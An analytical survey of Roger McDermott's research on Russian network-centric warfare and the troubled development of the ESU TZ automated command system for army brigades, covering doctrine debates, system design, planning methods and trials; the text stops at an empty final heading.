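# Roger McDermott on Russian network-centric warfare and the ESU TZ automated command system

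## McDermott, network-centric warfare and the Russian debate about it

Network-centric warfare links sensors, commanders and weapons in one information network so that a force can see, decide and strike faster than its enemy. The American admiral Arthur Cebrowski and the Pentagon official John Garstka set it out in 1998. Russian officers studied the idea closely and argued over it, and after the war with Georgia in August 2008 their leaders made it an aim of a sweeping military reform. Roger McDermott, a British analyst of the Russian military, has followed that effort since its early years. He gave much of his attention to ESU TZ, the automated command system for army brigades that President Vladimir Putin ordered in 2000 and that Russian industry repeatedly failed to finish on time.

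McDermott wrote weekly assessments for Eurasia Daily Monitor, a periodical of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, and longer studies for the Foreign Military Studies Office, a US Army research organisation that works from unclassified foreign sources. RUSI's author page, *Roger N. McDermott*, now lists him as a senior fellow of the Saratoga Foundation, also in Washington. He drew on the Russian General Staff journal Voyennaya Mysl ("Military Thought"), Russian defence weeklies and newspaper interviews with generals. He also spoke with Russian officers and experts, and these conversations remained useful until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, according to the acknowledgements in his *Russia’s Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*. He had no access to the army's current regulations, which are classified, as McDermott and Bartles (2020) acknowledge in *The Russian Military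 Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*. These sources are good evidence of what Russian officers thought and what the defence ministry wanted, but weaker evidence of how well the equipment worked.

### What the term covers

McDermott takes his definition of network-centric war from a 2018 Russian reference work by N. Tyutyunnikov, which he quotes in the Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia’s Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*. Tyutyunnikov calls it a concept of operations "oriented toward the achievement of information superiority". He says this superiority becomes combat power through a network that links sensors, decision-makers and "assets", meaning the weapons and units that act. The people on the network know what is happening around them, so command speeds up. The force then operates at a higher tempo, hits the enemy more effectively, loses fewer troops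 and coordinates better.

Russian writers often explain the gain in speed through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Jacob Kipp, an American scholar writing for the Jamestown Foundation, divided the loop into an informational part (observe and orient) and a kinetic part (decide and act). Industrial-age armies competed mainly in the kinetic part, through manoeuvre and firepower, while a networked army tries to win earlier, in the informational part, by understanding the situation sooner than its opponent.

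Command and control, or C2, means the people, procedures and equipment commanders use to direct their forces. ASU, the Russian abbreviation for "automated control system", is the general term for computerised command systems. ESU TZ (McDermott spells it YeSU TZ) is the ASU for Ground Forces brigades and the units below them. Western armies call the whole networked apparatus C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

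Military writers also divide war into three levels. Brigades and battalions in contact with the enemy belong to the tactical level, armies to the operational, and the national leadership to the strategic. McDermott and Bartles explain that in Russian usage the level depends on the scope of the mission, not just the size of the unit. A brigade fighting under an army-level headquarters is a tactical asset, but it may count as "tactical-operational" on an independent mission.

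### Why Russia wanted it after 2008

Russia won the five-day war with Georgia, but the fighting exposed serious weaknesses in its command. In *Russian Perspective on Network-Centric Warfare*, McDermott (2011) reports that a defence ministry source said in March 2010 that an order could still take up to a day to travel from Moscow to the battlefield. At the time, General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, was claiming that the new brigades could respond to a deployment order within one hour. Intelligence also failed in Georgia. Russian aircraft bombed disused airfields, a mistake that McDermott thinks open sources could have prevented.

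The war made the reform urgent, though planning had begun at least two years earlier. In his Jamestown Foundation paper, McDermott names three deeper worries: networked NATO forces to the west, a Chinese army acquiring similar capabilities to the east, and Russia's own lag in military technology. Since the Soviet collapse, Moscow had relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness, and it wanted other options. China was a greater concern than official statements suggested. Russian analysts watched a 2009 Chinese exercise, Stride, in which troops rehearsed operations at distances of up to 2,000 kilometres. One analyst, Aleksandr Khramchikhin, thought it resembled an intervention in Russia or Central Asia.

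Makarov made a simpler argument, based on the Iraq war. Under the old Russian rules, an attacker needed two or three times the enemy's strength to break him, and five or six times to be certain. Makarov told a newspaper that in 2003 the Iraqis had outnumbered the Americans by five or six to one and had collapsed within three weeks.

In Moscow in October 2010, McDermott interviewed Vitaly Shlykov, a retired colonel whom he calls the intellectual father of the reform. Shlykov told him that senior officers and politicians did not understand network-centric warfare very well, but understood it well enough to use it to "light a fire under" the defence industry and to give the reform an overall aim. When Russian generals promised a networked army by a certain date, they were therefore partly trying to put pressure on suppliers.

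McDermott's first long treatment of the subject was the 2011 study, written for the Foreign Military Studies Office. In it he argued that adopting network-centric warfare was the undeclared main purpose of the reform. He thought this explained why the army was replacing divisions with brigades, removing tiers of command, shrinking the officer corps and trying to create professional sergeants. His evidence came more from exercises than from speeches, since the army began testing new command systems in 2009 while it was still reorganising its units. He expected the transition to take ten to twenty years, whereas Makarov spoke of 2015 and, on another occasion, of two or three years.

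McDermott himself warned that linking the reform to such a grand purpose risked "talking up" what had been achieved, and the evidence supports that warning better than it supports the thesis. His later study for the same office, *The Brain of the Russian Army*, found no master plan. He compared the ministry to mechanics building a futuristic car without having been told what it should do. He also showed that Defence Minister Anatoliy Serdyukov had drawn on a 2004 report by a team under Shlykov, which listed fifteen features of leading armies that Russia lacked. The list includes joint commands, military police and mountain troops, but not computer networks. The narrower claim that the concept gave direction to procurement and to the overhaul of command holds up better. In November 2011 Makarov put a modern automated command system first among seven priorities.

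### Ogarkov's heirs and their critics

These ideas long predate the war in Georgia. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff in the early 1980s, argued that data processing, communications and precise conventional weapons were transforming war. Soviet theorists had first used the phrase "revolution in military affairs" for the effects of nuclear firepower, but under Ogarkov it came to refer to information technology. He expected future wars between states to be short and intense, with no time to mobilise reserves. The American analyst Michael Kofman has called the post-2008 changes the "Ogarkov reform inheritance", a description McDermott fully endorses.

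The war in Ukraine has counted against Ogarkov's forecast of short wars, but a Small Wars Journal article (2026) still ranks him among the major figures of Soviet military forecasting. The article describes how the front line freezes because each side can now easily detect and hit concentrated troops.

After 1991 Russian theorists disagreed about how far to follow him. McDermott sorts them into traditionalists, modernists and revolutionaries, a scheme he takes from *Iron Cannot Fight* by the Norwegian researcher Bukkvoll (2011). Bukkvoll distinguishes the camps by what they would give up for technology. Traditionalists wanted both advanced weapons and a mass army, modernists would give up manpower to get the weapons, and revolutionaries gave technology full priority. Traditionalists and modernists thought a poorer, less advanced Russia should respond to the West asymmetrically, by means unlike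 the West's own, while revolutionaries held that it must respond in kind or lose the ability to defend its sovereignty. McDermott defines the camps more loosely, by their attitudes to doctrine, and describes traditionalists as guardians of the lessons of the Second World War. He also sees modernists and revolutionaries gaining the upper hand together after 2008, whereas Bukkvoll saw a partial victory for the modernists.

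General Vladimir Slipchenko made the best-known case for radical change. He divided the history of war into six generations by technology, from ancient combat to a sixth generation fought with conventional precision weapons as destructive as tactical nuclear ones. He wrote in 1999 that drones and electronic warfare would open an offensive from air and space in such a war, with ground troops in support. Victory would come from destroying the enemy's economic infrastructure. Slipchenko called this "non-contact" war and thought it would eventually make nuclear weapons obsolete, because massed precision strikes could achieve the same ends.

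Two of his critics, Colonel V. V. Zhikharskiy and Valentin Rog, objected that he had based his theory on the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo campaign of 1999, and that neither showed the age of non-contact war had arrived. General Makhmut Gareev, president of the Academy of Military Sciences and the leading traditionalist, argued that Russia would still need ground forces because it had enormous territories to defend and might face threats from every side. He also argued that Afghanistan and Chechnya had shown the danger of underestimating urban combat, and that a skilful opponent could make precision weapons less effective. In 2009 he added that non-contact methods would have been difficult and politically risky in Georgia, where ordinary contact warfare had largely achieved Moscow's aims. This was awkward for the reformers, who had used the same five-day war to argue that reform was urgent.

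McDermott's accounts of Gareev's views are not quite consistent. In the Jamestown Foundation paper, McDermott describes him as highly sceptical of American progress and opposed to adopting network-centric warfare in Russia. In the 2011 study, McDermott writes that Gareev endorsed the reform and its pursuit of non-contact capabilities, provided that Russia also prepared for contact warfare. Both accounts can be true if Gareev objected to the concept as a replacement for mass and firepower but not to the technology itself. This would also fit Bukkvoll's description of the traditionalists, who wanted the technology as well as mass and firepower.

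### A theory of war or a way of controlling forces

Much of the later argument was about how to define network-centric warfare. Writing in Voyennaya Mysl in 2013, Colonel S. G. Chekinov and General S. A. Bogdanov described the American concept as a new way of directing forces, wherever they were and whatever their task, rather than a set of views on how to fight a modern war. They also wrote that American planners meant to use it offensively, opening a war with an information attack on the enemy's air defences that would hit control posts, communication centres and radars. In their account, the planners believed that an enemy who lost up to half of his control capability would have to give up.

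That same year, Major General I. N. Vorobyov and Colonel V. A. Kiselyov also described the concept as a system of views on controlling armed forces, and said it had three linked networks. One carries information and control, another handles intelligence and surveillance, and the third consists of the weapons. All three work in a single information space that is updated in near-real time. They went further than Chekinov and Bogdanov on the value of information, calling it a weapon in its own right that transforms fire, strikes and manoeuvre rather than merely supporting them.

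The three-part model was not a Russian invention. A Russian analysis of American thinking had laid out the same division in 2009, and General Vasiliy Burenok, director of a defence ministry research institute, used it in April 2010. Burenok added that the whole meaning of network-centric war was "acting faster than the enemy", and he criticised colleagues who reduced it to automating troop management. An army that automated its paperwork but still decided more slowly than its opponent would have wasted its money, and would be like a boxer who keeps missing and taking punches. If Russia could not outpace its opponents, he concluded, it should look for another approach, as China had by preparing to attack the command posts, communications hubs and satellites on which an American network depends. However, he saw risks in relying on such attacks alone.

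This disagreement bears directly on ESU TZ. If network-centric warfare is essentially a method of control, an automated command system nearly amounts to it, but if Burenok was right, such a system is only one component and is useless without good reconnaissance, accurate weapons and officers prepared to decide quickly. Makarov publicly took the broader view in 2010, when he corrected an interviewer who equated a new command system with network-centric capability.

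### Kondratyev and the race against time

The Russian writer McDermott followed most closely was Aleksandr Kondratyev, an officer in the GRU, Russian military intelligence, who by 2011 had published more than twenty articles on network-centric warfare and related subjects. Kondratyev supported the concept but was wary of enthusiasm for it. He argued that networking could make a force worth more than the sum of its parts, but that bad reconnaissance data would lead to bad decisions, and that connecting a tank to a network would not enable its shells to pierce armour they could not pierce before.

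By early 2013 the reform was in trouble. Serdyukov had gone, and his successor, Sergei Shoigu, was reviewing the results. McDermott (2013), in *Kondratyev, Network-Centric Warfare and the Race Against Time (Part One)*, asked why the generals still believed in networks when so much else was "in tatters", and looked to Kondratyev's recent articles for the answer. Kondratyev advised the forces to understand the concept before buying equipment. He considered Russia backward in microelectronics and communications, and expected a long transition. He wanted the forces to agree on what the term meant and build a database of terminology, develop the algorithms that combat tasks required, and audit every computer network they had or planned, to avoid wasting money. He didn't consider the concept a panacea, but saw no real alternative to it. He had also begun to present it as a comparatively cheap way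 to get more from existing forces.

The companion article, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Kondratyev, Network-Centric Warfare and the Race Against Time (Part Two)*, covers Kondratyev's views on American intelligence reform. US agencies were about to start a five-year move to shared cloud computing. Kondratyev doubted that this would produce a single information space, because merging huge existing databases is extremely hard, and he thought Russia would be wrong to follow blindly. He placed his hopes in an experimental Russian "control computer on a chip", two or three years from production, which might let Russia overtake the United States instead of catching up. This hope is hard to reconcile with his own view that Russia is weak in microelectronics. McDermott presented the idea as conditional but did not mention this tension.

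The "race against time" in the title is Russia's push into the information era, which Kondratyev regarded as a gamble the state had to take. He had written in 2009 that the armed forces would not implement their network-centric concept until after 2020.

### Russian terms for a borrowed idea

McDermott insists that Russia was not copying the United States, and part of his evidence is that Russian theorists had their own concepts and vocabulary. Since the 1990s they had written of the reconnaissance-strike complex and the reconnaissance-fire complex, which join intelligence, command, targeting and weapons in one chain. In the early 2000s they added reconnaissance-strike and reconnaissance-fire "systems", and by 2009 an "information-strike system". None of these is an exact equivalent of network-centric warfare, but the reconnaissance-fire system is the nearest, according to the Jamestown Foundation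 paper. When Russian authors used the phrase "network-centric", they were usually describing Western armies or working out how Russia might use the idea.

Some analysts claimed in 2012 that Russia was well on its way to its own network-centric doctrine, built by reapplying the reconnaissance-strike system. Kondratyev had rejected the idea that the two were equivalent in 2011. McDermott reports him as arguing that the network-centric concept should raise the combat potential of whole formations within a single information space, and that Russia could not claim to have it already under an older name.

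The claim of "not copying" is therefore true in a limited sense. Russian specialists studied foreign failures as well as successes, including Sweden's abandoned attempt, and doubted that American methods would suit their own forces. But they took the definition, the OODA loop and the three-network model largely from American work, and McDermott concedes that nobody produced an equally developed Russian version between 2009 and 2013. The hardest part to adapt was the ability of units to organise themselves from below without waiting for orders, which a 2010 General Staff collection lists as a feature of network-centric war. McDermott saw that this would mean replacing a rigidly vertical system of command, and thought that few Russian officers or officials had grasped how radical a change they had begun.

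## How the automated command system is meant to work

Russia set out to build a command system that would keep the vertical chain of command but make it faster. Reports travel up the chain, orders travel down, and each headquarters is supposed to work from the same picture of the battle. McDermott and Bartles describe the system in detail, mostly as its designers meant it to work.

### From the squad to Moscow

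Soldiers and officers enter their losses, morale, equipment condition, and remaining ammunition and fuel into the system. Most Russian depictions show them using tablets at squad and platoon level and laptops, typically in command vehicles, from company level upward. The software combines these entries and relays them to the next higher headquarters, while drones and satellites reportedly supply data on the enemy in near-real time. Both kinds of information appear on a shared digital map, much like the one in the US Army's FBCB2 system, which many Russian writers grudgingly admired.

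McDermott's 2021 Jamestown Foundation study, *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*, gives performance figures for ESU TZ from its lead developer, the Voronezh company Sozvezdiye. With a probability of 0.95, the system should collect and map data within 10 minutes, send tasks to subordinates within five, and locate the vehicles of the commander and his subordinates within one. The commander should be able to make and plot his decision within 60 minutes. Sozvezdiye also promises a command cycle three times faster than without automation. These are the manufacturer's figures, given without trial results. Ten minutes is a long delay on a battlefield, since a tank company moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in that time.

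ESU TZ covers every level from the individual soldier to the brigade or division. Above it, Akatsiya-M serves the headquarters of Russia's twelve combined-arms armies and four army corps. An army commander uses it to direct his own units and to work with any naval, air or airborne units attached to him. The Airborne Forces have a separate system, Andromeda-D. Akatsiya-M connects to the National Defense Management Center (NTsUO) in Moscow, which opened in December 2014 and lets political and military leaders follow operations in real time. The joint strategic commands sit between the armies and Moscow, and each controls nearly all the forces in its region in wartime. McDermott and Bartles expected the NTsUO to be fully connected to the levels below it by about 2027.

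Published accounts disagree about this layout. Armada International's *Of Strelets and Andromeda*, a review of a handbook by Norman Wade, places ESU TZ at the top, linking Moscow to the military districts and armies, and puts Akatsiya-M in brigades and divisions. The arrangement McDermott and Bartles describe is more likely, because the concept Putin approved in 2000 has the words "at the Tactical Level" in its title. The Moscow analyst Petr Nikolayev, whom McDermott quotes, also describes a system that stops at the division.

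How the command systems connect to weapons is less clear. A separate Russian system, Strelets, sends target data from scouts to artillery, aircraft and ships. It reportedly exchanges data with the command systems, but Russia has not disclosed how closely they are integrated. If Burenok was right that a command system is of little use without reconnaissance and accurate fire, outsiders lack important information about how well the command systems would work.

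### Computers and radios

The laptops have sealed aluminium cases and reportedly work at temperatures from −40 to +50 °C. They run a Russian operating system based on Linux because Moscow distrusts American software, though McDermott and Bartles think they almost certainly contain foreign microprocessors. The command network normally has no connection to the internet, but the army worries that an enemy could insert malicious code through a radio or cable link to corrupt databases or issue false orders. It uses encryption and antivirus software to reduce the risk.

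Two groups of radios carry most of the data. For long distances, the army uses high-frequency sets of 500 watts or more, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to reach beyond the horizon. The main family is the R-166 Artek, and the newer one is the R-176 Antey. McDermott and Bartles infer from this reliance on high-frequency radio that the Ground Forces are short of satellite capacity.

Tactical units use radios of up to 100 watts. The standard family, the R-168 Akveduk, carries digital data and resists jamming, but the portable versions are too bulky for soldiers on foot. The newer R-187 Azart is a software-defined radio, meaning its software determines how it transmits, and it encrypts its traffic. Its three versions have ranges of 4, 12 and 40 kilometres, which a relay on a drone can extend. In 2020 the older Artek and Akveduk were still the most common, so the promised speed of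 the network depended partly on how quickly the army could replace them.

For part of their account of the Azart radio, McDermott and Bartles relied on an article by Colonel General Khalil Arslanov, then the head of military communications. Meduza's *Russia sentences former top military commander to 17 years in prison* (2025) reports that a Russian court sentenced him in July 2025 for embezzlement and bribery, and that he maintains his innocence. The New Times reports that he was also accused of fraud in supplying Azart radios to the army. Mind's *China has stopped supplying components for secret radios*, citing the Russian outlet RBC, alleges that the supposedly Russian radios came from China almost ready-made, and that the manufacturer failed to deliver a defence order when problems arose with the supply. These reports don't prove that the radios work badly, but they make Arslanov a less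 reliable source on them and cast doubt on how fast the army could obtain more.

### The commander's plan and the staff's arithmetic

McDermott and Bartles think automation suits the Russian army particularly well because of how its officers plan. In the US Army, the commander gives guidance, the staff develops several courses of action, and the commander approves one, so a strong staff can make up for a weak commander. A Russian commander works out the course of action himself, deciding which enemy units to destroy, with what and in what order, and where to make the main effort. He often sketches this on a map. His staff then checks the plan by calculation and adjusts it. The final order is a map signed by the commander and his chief of staff, sometimes with two or three pages of text.

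One person can do this because he rarely has to devise new tactics. Official combat regulations set out standard tactics, and units rehearse them as battle drills. In *The Russian Way of War*, the source for much of the 2020 account, Grau and Bartles write that commanders choose from a "menu" of known tactics and combine simple ones into manoeuvres that can look complicated. McDermott and Bartles compare this to an American football team that has a book of rehearsed plays and calls one at the line of scrimmage. Such a team acts quickly but does badly when it needs a play it has not practised.

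The main calculation is the "correlation of forces and means". Planners compare the combat power of the two sides after adjusting for the number and quality of weapons, training, terrain, morale, experience, and whether each side is attacking or defending. This gives them an estimated probability of success, the best line of attack, and the likely rate of advance. Computers now do much of this work. Officers used to speed it up with nomograms, printed charts on which a straight line drawn across several scales gives the answer.

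*Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of "Thinking Red"* (Boyer and Battersby, 2025), a paper for the US Army's training command, draws on Reach, Kilambi and Cozad's *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* to explain the underlying model. Planners plot how the two forces wear each other down until one is annihilated. Since few units fight to the last man, they set a point at which the loser gives up, and adjust the inputs until their own side keeps the strength they want. By the older, cruder rules of thumb in an American diagram from the early 1990s, a Russian force can defend a prepared position against an enemy three times its size and delay one six times its size. Boyer and Battersby criticise the newer method as deterministic because it leaves too little room for human will and for differences between the parts of a force.

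This kind of procedure is easy to computerise because the staff mainly supplies values for known formulas. NATO planning relies more on estimates that people write, so McDermott and Bartles expect similar computers to help NATO less. They also report that a Russian motorised rifle brigade has only five people in its operations section, one of them a civilian, and that typical staff procedures take up 200 working hours a week. Boyer and Battersby count 56 soldiers in the equivalent section of an American Stryker brigade. Planning supply and maintenance for a brigade battle used to take the Russian section up to a day and now takes three hours.

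Russia aims to produce a complete battle plan in under six hours, and Russian sources estimate that the most advanced foreign armies take eight. The six hours are a target and the eight are a guess, so they are not evidence that a Russian brigade plans faster than a NATO one.

Boyer and Battersby cite the 2020 study but differ from it on how the commander decides. In their version, he gives his staff an initial plan, the staff assesses several feasible courses of action in a decision matrix, and he then chooses one. The difference is important because a computer that helps compare several options can influence the choice itself, whereas it only has to do the checking if the commander simply decides and the staff checks his decision.

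### Four ways to take a hill

McDermott and Bartles found almost nothing in the Russian media about how software would fit into this process, so they reproduced Reach's translation of a 2012 post by the Russian military blogger dragon_first_ru. The commander of the Ground Forces, Vladimir Chirkin, had just called for software that would give commanders "intellectual support". The blogger took this to mean that the software would devise and compare courses of action by itself, and he worked through an example to see what that would involve.

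A battalion has to take a hill that the enemy intends to defend stubbornly. The program needs the objective and the criteria for success in mathematical form. The criteria include the time available, the damage to the enemy, and limits on losses and ammunition. The program also needs data on the weather, the terrain, neighbouring units and the battalion's own condition. It then takes four courses of action from the combat regulations and scores each on every criterion, with 5 as the best mark. The figures, options and criteria below are illustrative.

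| Course of action | Speed | Damage to enemy | Ammunition saved | Own losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frontal attack after artillery fire | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| B. Flanking attack | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| C. Night attack without artillery fire | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| D. Helicopter landing behind the hill | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Option A has the highest total, but its 0 for losses means that casualties would exceed the permitted limit and leave the battalion unfit to fight. The total doesn't reflect this, because unacceptable losses lower it no more than a very slow attack would. The program therefore has to check each score separately, and if one is unacceptable, it returns to the step where it defined the option.

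Suppose the commander keeps the frontal attack but orders a longer bombardment. The score for losses might rise to 2, while speed falls to 3 and ammunition to 2. The frontal attack now totals 12, and the flanking attack leads with 13. Any change can reorder the table like this, so the cycle repeats until the program finds an acceptable option or reports that the battalion cannot take the hill with what it has. The blogger asked his readers to imagine a commander's state of mind on receiving that message.

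Russian norms give a brigade commander and staff working without automation 35 minutes for this stage. The blogger put the number of parameters at about 40 for each option, which makes 160 values for four options, or roughly 13 seconds for each value. A second pass through the loop would halve the time for each value. He doubted that even software could finish in time, but a computer can process 160 numbers in a fraction of a second. Gathering the numbers is much harder. To know how much ammunition every weapon has left, for example, the army would need additional systems that constantly update this data, and the blogger thought their cost unjustified.

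### The argument over automating the choice

The blogger's main objection was that nobody had reliable values to put in the table. Researchers would need a large collection of real decisions by battalion commanders, with carefully measured results, and no such collection existed. He knew of no figures for how much a flanking attack gains from using two platoons instead of one, or for what a night attack is worth if the enemy has better night-vision equipment. Fatigue, surprise and trust between units also matter more in a small battle than in a large operation, and they are the hardest things to measure.

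Higher headquarters already had programs of this type. The blogger wrote that in exercises their plans were generic, easy for an enemy to predict, and based on the principle "cover everything, give up nothing, and don't take risks". He expected a tactical version to keep reporting that commanders lacked the resources to succeed, although small units have often beaten stronger opponents.

He wanted software to do the more modest job of drawing the commander's decision quickly, sending it to subordinates, keeping the map up to date and identifying the targets whose loss would most disrupt enemy command. He also asked for common data formats, more radios in armoured vehicles and, later, mesh networks, in which each radio can relay traffic for the others. McDermott and Bartles introduce him as someone who believes an algorithm-based system is feasible. That is hard to reconcile with the post,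 where he calls choosing a course of action by such calculations a dead end and describes the generals' attempts to hand this work to a computer as futile and harmful.

Their own conclusion is much more favourable. They accept that the Russian process is rigid, but argue that rigidity makes it fast, which is its greatest strength, and that an ASU makes it faster still by testing courses of action and distributing orders quickly. Part of this argument holds despite the blogger's criticism. Automation can save hours in calculating march times, fuel needs and the number of shells required for a target, because these follow from fairly reliable formulas. No such formula gives the outcome of an assault on a hill, and faster calculation will not correct a bad estimate of it. The idea of automated advice for commanders nevertheless returned in 2019 with claims for ISBU, a decision aid using artificial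 intelligence.

Speed also has a drawback if the enemy can guess the plan. Boyer and Battersby advise American planners to exploit Russian rigidity by creating events the plan does not allow for. T2COM G2's *Russian Orders Process (Think like a Russian Commander)* (2026), a US Army training video, also describes the Russian process as faster, but warns that it can leave tactical commanders less able to adapt to changing conditions.

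### Commanders who wait for information

McDermott and Bartles also give a warning that is hard to reconcile with their case for speed. Western officers who worked with Russians on peacekeeping operations in the Balkans noticed that Russian commanders delayed decisions until the last possible moment. They began planning only when they were confident they had enough information, whereas an American or NATO commander starts as soon as information begins to arrive. In a war between two networked armies, each side would attack the other's network. A Russian commander might then wait for reports that never arrive, or decide without them and feel "partially blinded".

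NATO armies try to prepare for a disrupted network through mission command. Subordinates know the purpose behind an order, so they can change their actions when the situation changes or communications fail. McDermott and Bartles write that Russian commanders at the lower tactical levels have little or no equivalent, because their superiors spell out exactly what counts as success. They also saw no sign that Russia's large exercises prepared commanders for a disrupted network.

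The evidence about waiting is thin. It comes mainly from an American officer's 2003 article on a Russian airborne brigade in the Balkans and from conversations with US officers and officials in 2018. Peacekeepers often have time to wait, and the same commanders might behave differently in the fast war of manoeuvre they train for. Battle drills might also help, since a battalion that has rehearsed an attack needs fewer messages to carry it out. McDermott's 2020 study finds "less scope for flexibility" in the Russian process than in NATO's, but the nearly identical sentence in his 2021 Jamestown Foundation study has "more" instead of "less". Both studies conclude that a networked army has a greater need for commanders who can decide quickly and delegate authority, which the Russian system had not traditionally required of them.

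## Why ESU TZ was late and did not fit with other systems

Sozvezdiye's performance targets for ESU TZ describe a finished system, which the army lacked for most of the two decades after Putin's order. Soviet designers had already tried to build a similar system, Manevr. Robert Nikolayev, who worked on it from 1983, told Izvestia that it performed well but that the armed forces' communications directorate saw it as a threat and shut it down. *VDV Day*, a page of posts from a blog on Russian defence policy, repeats his account, which rests on his memory of his own project. General Makarov counted 16 separate command systems in the Soviet forces. ESU TZ was meant to end the use of separate systems at the tactical level.

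### Trials at Alabino

Testing of ESU TZ began in 2006. In January 2010 Putin, by then prime minister, visited Sozvezdiye in Voronezh and complained that earlier decisions had come to nothing. The armed forces still had no general designer for automated command, no organisation to set a common technical policy, and no dedicated programme to concentrate funding. Putin had led the country or its government throughout that decade, so these were failures of his administration as well as of industry. Sozvezdiye had grown out of a research institute for military communications, and some Russian journalists thought running such a broad project required other expertise.

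The month before, troops had tried the equipment in a battalion exercise at the Alabino training ground near Moscow, and it broke down often. The army also tested it against electronic jamming, which blocked the system and stopped mobile phones and some hospital equipment in the area from working. This detail comes from a Russkiy Newsweek report summarised in *The Annual Report*, another page from the same blog. A Sozvezdiye representative admitted the jamming had worked but said changing transmitters would get round it.

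The company also insisted that ESU TZ was no harder to use than a mobile phone. But McDermott and Bartles report that officers and soldiers in the 2010 trials found the graphics on their laptops and hand-held devices too complex and detailed to use. McDermott and Bartles considered the public admission of concern about whether the system would survive in combat a much more serious problem. Makarov had said in February 2010 that ESU TZ would be ready by November.

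Dmitry Kandaurov, a Moscow specialist in automated command, estimated how long it would take to draw a brigade commander's map with the system's clumsy graphics. McDermott reported this estimate in August 2011 in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Command and Control*. Such a map may carry 1,500 to 2,500 tactical symbols, and in state tests in May 2011 an operator needed 18 to 20 seconds on average to plot one. At 18 seconds each, plotting them all takes 7.5 to 12.5 hours. Selecting and editing them brings the total to about 30 hours of work. Kandaurov allowed for several people sharing the job and concluded that a complete map would take around 20 hours, twice the standard time for drawing one by hand.

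The last step looks too pessimistic, because the five people in a brigade's operations section would finish 30 hours of work in six if they could divide it evenly. But six hours is still six times the 60 minutes in Sozvezdiye's specification, and it is all the time Russia hoped to allow for a complete battle plan.

### Who should have written the requirements

In late July 2011 the government's Military-Industrial Commission described the remaining faults as "minor issues" that would be gone by the end of the year. But Vadim Potapov, the chief designer of ESU TZ, complained that the military had still not settled how commanders at different levels should formulate tasks in digital form, and that its principles for combat kept changing. He added that the contract for the pilot project dated only from 29 July. The defence ministry accused the manufacturers of delaying, and the manufacturers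 replied that nobody had told them exactly what the military wanted to see on the screens. McDermott reported that the impasse had stopped trials due at Alabino in October.

A trial took place there after all. McDermott (2011), in *Russian Automated Command and Control*, reported that the ministry had classified this latest test with the 5th Motorised Rifle Brigade. Potapov said that it involved 1,700 pieces of equipment. He expected the army to accept the system before the end of the year and mentioned no problems. McDermott suspected that the secrecy hid some, and he noted speculation by the Russian defence expert Mikhail Rastopshin that the equipment would not survive long in battle. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a fault, but Potapov's forecast was wrong. In the summer of 2012 Putin said that the test model still did not fully meet the ministry's requirements.

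Lieutenant General Sergei Skokov oversaw the development and testing of ESU TZ as chief of the Ground Forces' main staff, and resigned in the summer of 2011. According to an account by the journalist Sergei Konovalov that October, Skokov thought the ministry was more to blame than the developers. In this view, the ministry had concentrated on what each command post does once the fighting starts and neglected the preparation beforehand. It wanted network-centric methods but kept its old ways of planning and fighting, and its algorithms did not fit current conditions.

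An anonymous officer had earlier given much the same reason for Skokov's resignation, saying that the army was wasting money on automating Second World War-style operations. Both stories came from Nezavisimaya Gazeta and its military supplement, so they may share a source, and McDermott was not certain that the published critique reflected Skokov's views. If it did, Skokov, the general who had represented the customer, largely agreed with the chief designer.

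### Kavkaz 2012 and the rival system

Kavkaz 2012 ("Caucasus 2012"), a large exercise in southern Russia, was partly meant to test digital command, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Plans “Kavkaz-2012” as Test for Southern Military District*. RIA Novosti's *Kavkaz-2012 Military Drills to Begin in South Russia* (2012) reported that up to 8,000 people and more than 200 vehicles would take part from 17 to 23 September, under Makarov's direction. Afterwards the General Staff received a report listing more than 200 faults in ESU TZ, 160 of them recorded as human error.

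This leaves at least 40 technical faults. The design probably caused some of the user errors too, since a crowded display can lead an officer to pick the wrong symbol. Sozvezdiye's spokesman nevertheless concluded, conveniently for the company, that officers and soldiers did not yet understand how to use the system.

McDermott has given two versions of what happened next. In March 2013, relying mainly on Izvestia, he wrote in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Armed Forces Await Automated Command and Control* that the Military-Industrial Commission had demanded the rejection of ESU TZ in favour of Zarya-25, a rival developed by a state research institute for economics and management systems. Dmitry Rogozin pushed ESU TZ through anyway, helped by the fact that Zarya-25 would not begin testing until 2015. According to the 2020 study, the General Staff instead recommended ending Sozvezdiye's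 contract and choosing an alternative, which the study does not name but also describes as being in early design. In this version, Rogozin then won the company time to repair the faults.

The two versions are compatible, since both bodies may have wanted to drop the system, but Rogozin's role in the first is odd. McDermott and Bartles call him a deputy defence minister, but the Gaidar Institute's *Unplaced Defense Order Is Unlikely to Be Executed* shows that in November 2012 he was a deputy prime minister and chaired the Military-Industrial Commission. If the 2013 account is right, he rescued a system that his own commission had wanted to reject, and McDermott does not explain why. The General Staff version avoids this problem, but it rests partly on conversations with Russian experts in December 2016, four years after the event. In both versions, the army kept ESU TZ when the alternative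 existed mostly on paper.

McDermott thought in 2013 that ESU TZ might be "a second best choice", citing an article of 4 December 2012, and he called Rogozin's push premature. Under the new plan, a training centre at Kalininets, near Moscow, would receive the first brigade set by the end of 2013. The eleven branches of the Ground Forces' education centre would follow, and combined-arms brigades would begin to receive theirs by 2015. Kandaurov thought this order was backwards. He wanted to equip ordinary units first, train them in simple classrooms inside the brigades, and later choose specialists from the people who had used the system. His plan would have exposed practical faults sooner, but it would also have given working brigades a system that had just failed an exercise.

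Official opinion had changed by autumn 2016, when the ministry and the General Staff judged the tests at the Kavkaz 2016 exercise successful. McDermott and Bartles infer that industry had fixed some, and perhaps all, of the technical faults. The signals command, which counted thirteen subsystems in the overall system, still called for more work on it. In December 2017 Defence Minister Shoigu announced that ESU TZ now met the ministry's requirements and that troops had used it successfully in training. All of these assessments came from the institution buying the system, and none included a list of faults to compare with the 200 from 2012.

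### The price of a brigade set

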